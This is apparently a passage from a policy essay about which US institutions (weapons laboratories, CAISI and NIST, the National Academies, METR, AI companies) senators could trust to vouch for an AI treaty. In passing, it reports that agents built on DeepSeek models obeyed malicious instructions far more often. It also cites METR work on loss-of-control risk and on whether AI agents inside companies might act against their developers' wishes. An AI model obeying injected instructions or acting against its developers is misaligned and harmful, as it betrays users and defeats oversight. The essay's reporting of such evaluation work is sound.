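Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia together have roughly 40,000 staff and long experience of explaining secret science to Congress. Their required annual reports cover warheads, not AI. But Trump's June memorandum directs the Secretary of Energy, along with the Pentagon and intelligence officials, to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could include joint testing.

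The laboratories already test AI for nuclear risks. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) describes a filter, built with the laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration, that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The filter sorted 96 per cent of conversations correctly in early tests. Only people who knew weapons secrets could say which questions were worrying, so a senator would have good reason to trust the laboratories on that point. Their knowledge of warheads would help much less in judging whether the country could safely stop building larger models.

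The three weapons laboratories have nothing like the lead in AI that they had in warhead design. Livermore's El Capitan, which topped the world ranking of supercomputers in late 2024, draws about 30 megawatts. Finke discusses commercial AI data centres on the scale of a gigawatt, more than 30 times as much. The laboratories are also customers of the AI companies. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at all three laboratories.

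A director would also have less to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), writing from another Energy Department laboratory but giving only their own views, compare the two fields in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They note that the INF Treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside, and that inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Any trained expert could check such a reading, but researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that all their colleagues would accept. A director who vouched for an AI agreement could therefore expect other experts to contradict the judgement, as Harold Brown and Edward Teller contradicted each other over missile defence in 1963.

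The laboratories still have an advantage because senators of both parties are used to asking them whether something dangerous is under control, and that habit is hard to create quickly.

### CAISI and NIST

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's main civilian body for testing AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, and its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

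CAISI's whole job is testing models, so it is the obvious candidate, but Congress has given it little money or protection. It received up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish it in law, with $20 million a year. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

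CAISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to see major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these did not cover every leading developer or require the government to publish what it found. CAISI did publish its findings on DeepSeek, a Chinese company. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models performed worse than leading American ones, and that software agents running on its most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions as agents running on the American models. Anyone could download DeepSeek's models and repeat the tests, which makes the report more credible. But the administration welcomed the finding that Chinese models were worse, so a senator would have learned more from an unwelcome finding about an American model.

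The centre has since become less independent. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet (2026), *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. By November a White House office had asked officials at the centre to report to it informally (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). By then the centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)).

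These changes may have sensible reasons, such as better coordination with the NSA, but they would still make an endorsement less convincing. If a president signed an AI treaty and officials who answered to the president's staff then declared it safe, senators from the other party would learn very little. CAISI also has no programme of its own that the treaty's limits would threaten, so nobody would see its consent as a concession.

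NIST itself is better established, having set technical standards since 1901. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform the agency announced in July 2026 for grading AI models on data that developers have not seen. NIST also writes the government's encryption standards, and late in 2026 that work gave it a chance to show how quickly it could judge an AI company's discovery.

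### How experts judged Anthropic's cryptography results

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that one of its internal Claude models had found. New American encryption standards rely on this branch of mathematics to resist quantum computers. One paper described a new attack, and an untrained reader could easily have concluded that the standards had failed.

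A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, responded almost at once. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack did not break the two main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards. On 3 December, NIST said that it had also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

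Experts rarely give senators an answer as useful as the panel's, which separated what was at risk from what was not, warned that this could change, and still told people what to do. The laboratory directors tried to do the same in 1999, but senators used their cautions as a reason to vote no.

The cryptographers had an easier task, though. Their question was narrow, and Anthropic had published its proofs in a form that computers could check, so the panel did not have to trust the company. Nobody can prove mathematically whether the United States would be safe with a limit on training, and much of the evidence would belong to companies or the government. NIST also had a stake, because it had chosen the standards. Agreement from an outside panel mattered more because NIST had to drop one of its random number generators in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness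 in it.

Another warning from the same week shows how much the published proofs helped. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that American officials urged a faster switch to the new standards because of separate discoveries about the encryption now in use, but these were unpublished, so outsiders could not check them.

### The National Academies and other expert panels

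The National Academies could assemble a similar panel for an AI agreement. Congress chartered the original academy in 1863 and required it to study scientific questions whenever a government department asked. Members do not answer to the president, and panellists can get security clearances. The academies' reports on the test ban have held up well, but the first came out almost three years after the Senate voted. Sponsors pay for each study separately, so the academies have no standing budget for AI, and they have no regular access to unreleased models.

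A long study also suits warheads better than AI. In March 2025 the academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* concluded that no existing AI tool could design a new virus from scratch. That September, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported working viruses whose entire genomes an AI model had generated. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the scientists used a known virus as a template, so the academies weren't simply wrong. But a senator relying on their report would have needed an update within six months.

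A standing panel would be quicker. Finke considers a council of experts that would meet regularly and decide when it was safe to relax a limit on AI. Businesses with money at stake would try hard to meet the council's conditions, whether or not the danger had fallen, and supporters of the limit might try just as hard to block any change. A panel that vouched for the original agreement would face the same pressures. It would also have no forces or laboratories of its own, so it could recommend safeguards but could not hold out for them as the chiefs did.

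### What METR could and could not publish

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It has no legal authority, but it has seen more of what happens inside AI companies than most outsiders. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes three main lines of work, on AI capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring, all meant to help companies manage risks and governments keep track of them.

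METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The same page lists 15 reports on AI models. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developers, and the other three covered Chinese models that anyone could download. So in practice METR studies an unreleased model only when the company lets it.

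Anthropic let METR see a great deal in 2026. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed staff about 15 times and examined internal figures on computing, headcount and test scores. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were unsure of the estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. When they included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times.

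In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it conceded that the true figure might plausibly be above 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR read both versions, and that access made a difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, although it cited its expectations of future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

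METR's finding is more convincing because it seems to have surprised METR. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected a substantial speed-up. People who worry about AI would normally expect an organisation like METR to find danger, and senators would probably expect it to support limits. Its judgement would be more persuasive if it ever said a limit was unnecessary or badly designed.

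But the public could not check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR had, however, secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether they mattered to METR's conclusions. It added that much of the removed evidence could support more than one interpretation.

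The public cannot read the laboratory directors' annual reports, so secrecy alone doesn't make METR weaker than a director. But cabinet secretaries must pass the directors' reports to the president unchanged, and the president must then send them to Congress. Anthropic decided what to remove from METR's report, and no law entitles a senator to see it. A committee could subpoena the company, as Mowshowitz and the journalist Kelsey Piper have urged. That might work once, but companies that let evaluators in voluntarily might then be more careful about what they show them.

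Companies don't always remove so much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR identified some exceptions, but otherwise the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The later assessment covered what speeds up AI research, which is a valuable trade secret. An agreement to slow AI research would depend on that kind of evidence.

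### Why the best informed are the least independent

In 1963 the government owned the warheads, the test sites, the data and the buildings where the scientists worked. Fujimoto and Benz, citing an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, list private companies' lead in developing AI as one of the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. They warn that companies racing each other may undervalue the national interest. Senators who want to know what a model twice as large could do would get the best answer from people who work for a company that hopes to sell it.

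Weapons laboratories had a stake too. Bruce Tarter asked for funding in the same testimony that assessed stockpile stewardship, and Harold Agnew lobbied Carter against a test ban that would have ended much of his laboratory's work. Senators still relied on their laboratories, and excluding every witness with a stake would have left the Senate with no one to ask about any arms control treaty since 1963.

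This reply shows that senators need not ignore the companies, but a laboratory's interests were easier to allow for. Senators knew that weapons scientists wanted tests and money, and both appeared in public budgets. Experts from the other laboratories had access to the same kind of secrets and could challenge a director's findings. The government could also order a laboratory to hand over its data. An AI company has no such official critics, only competitors, and it keeps its data from them.

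It is also hard to tell whether a company's interests favour an agreement. A limit on training would reduce a growing company's sales, which should make its support surprising. But a company that is ahead might welcome a limit that stops its rivals from catching up. Suppose, with invented numbers as in the earlier Bayes' rule examples, that a senator thinks an agreement is 60 per cent likely to be safe and needs to be 75 per cent sure.

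| What the senator believes about the company | Safe agreements it would back | Unsafe agreements it would back | Confidence after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would lose money from a limit | 40% | 5% | 92% |
| It would gain from a limit | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| Either is equally likely | 67.5% | 47.5% | 68% |

A company that clearly stood to lose from an agreement could win this senator's vote, but even an honest company could not if its motives were unclear. Several rival companies might be more persuasive together, especially if some were behind and expected a limit to keep them behind.

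The government can also pressure companies. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A company that needs officials' goodwill might support a president's agreement, much as a general who fears dismissal might.

Individual scientists, particularly those who have left their companies, might be more persuasive than the companies themselves. Like retired officers, former employees can speak freely but no longer see current secrets. However, many still own shares in the company, and their knowledge goes out of date much faster than an officer's. A former commander's understanding of submarines might be useful for ten years, while an AI researcher who left in the spring may know little about that autumn's models.

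### Whom do senators and officials trust on AI?

Since no AI treaty has come before the Senate, the evidence comes mostly from bills and remarks about domestic rules. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme in the Energy Department. They could have chosen CAISI, which had already been set up to test models. Their choice suggests that members of both parties still see some value in the department's experience with dangerous technology.

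Many members of the House prefer CAISI. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the science committee, wanted to give it more than the $20 million a year in Obernolte's bill, and every Democrat on the committee voted for the bill. House members don't vote on treaties, but a law would give CAISI some of the standing it lacks.

The administration has been less willing to leave testing to NIST. When Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. Trump's order a year later had the head of the NSA decide which models were dangerous, and required agencies only to consult NIST about the tests. A Democrat who admired the old institute and a Republican who shared Lutnick's opinion of it would probably not accept the same official's word today.

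Senators have sometimes treated company leaders as the natural experts on AI. At a hearing in May 2023, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether he would be qualified to run a new agency to regulate AI. Altman replied that he loved his current job. That September, Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, invited Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others to brief senators in private. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stayed away and objected to taking advice from "the biggest monopolists in the world".

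In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated the dangers of AI to persuade Congress to impose rules on everyone that would suit Anthropic. Hawley worried instead that companies would persuade Congress not to regulate them. Either man could dismiss Anthropic's endorsement of a treaty without looking at the evidence.
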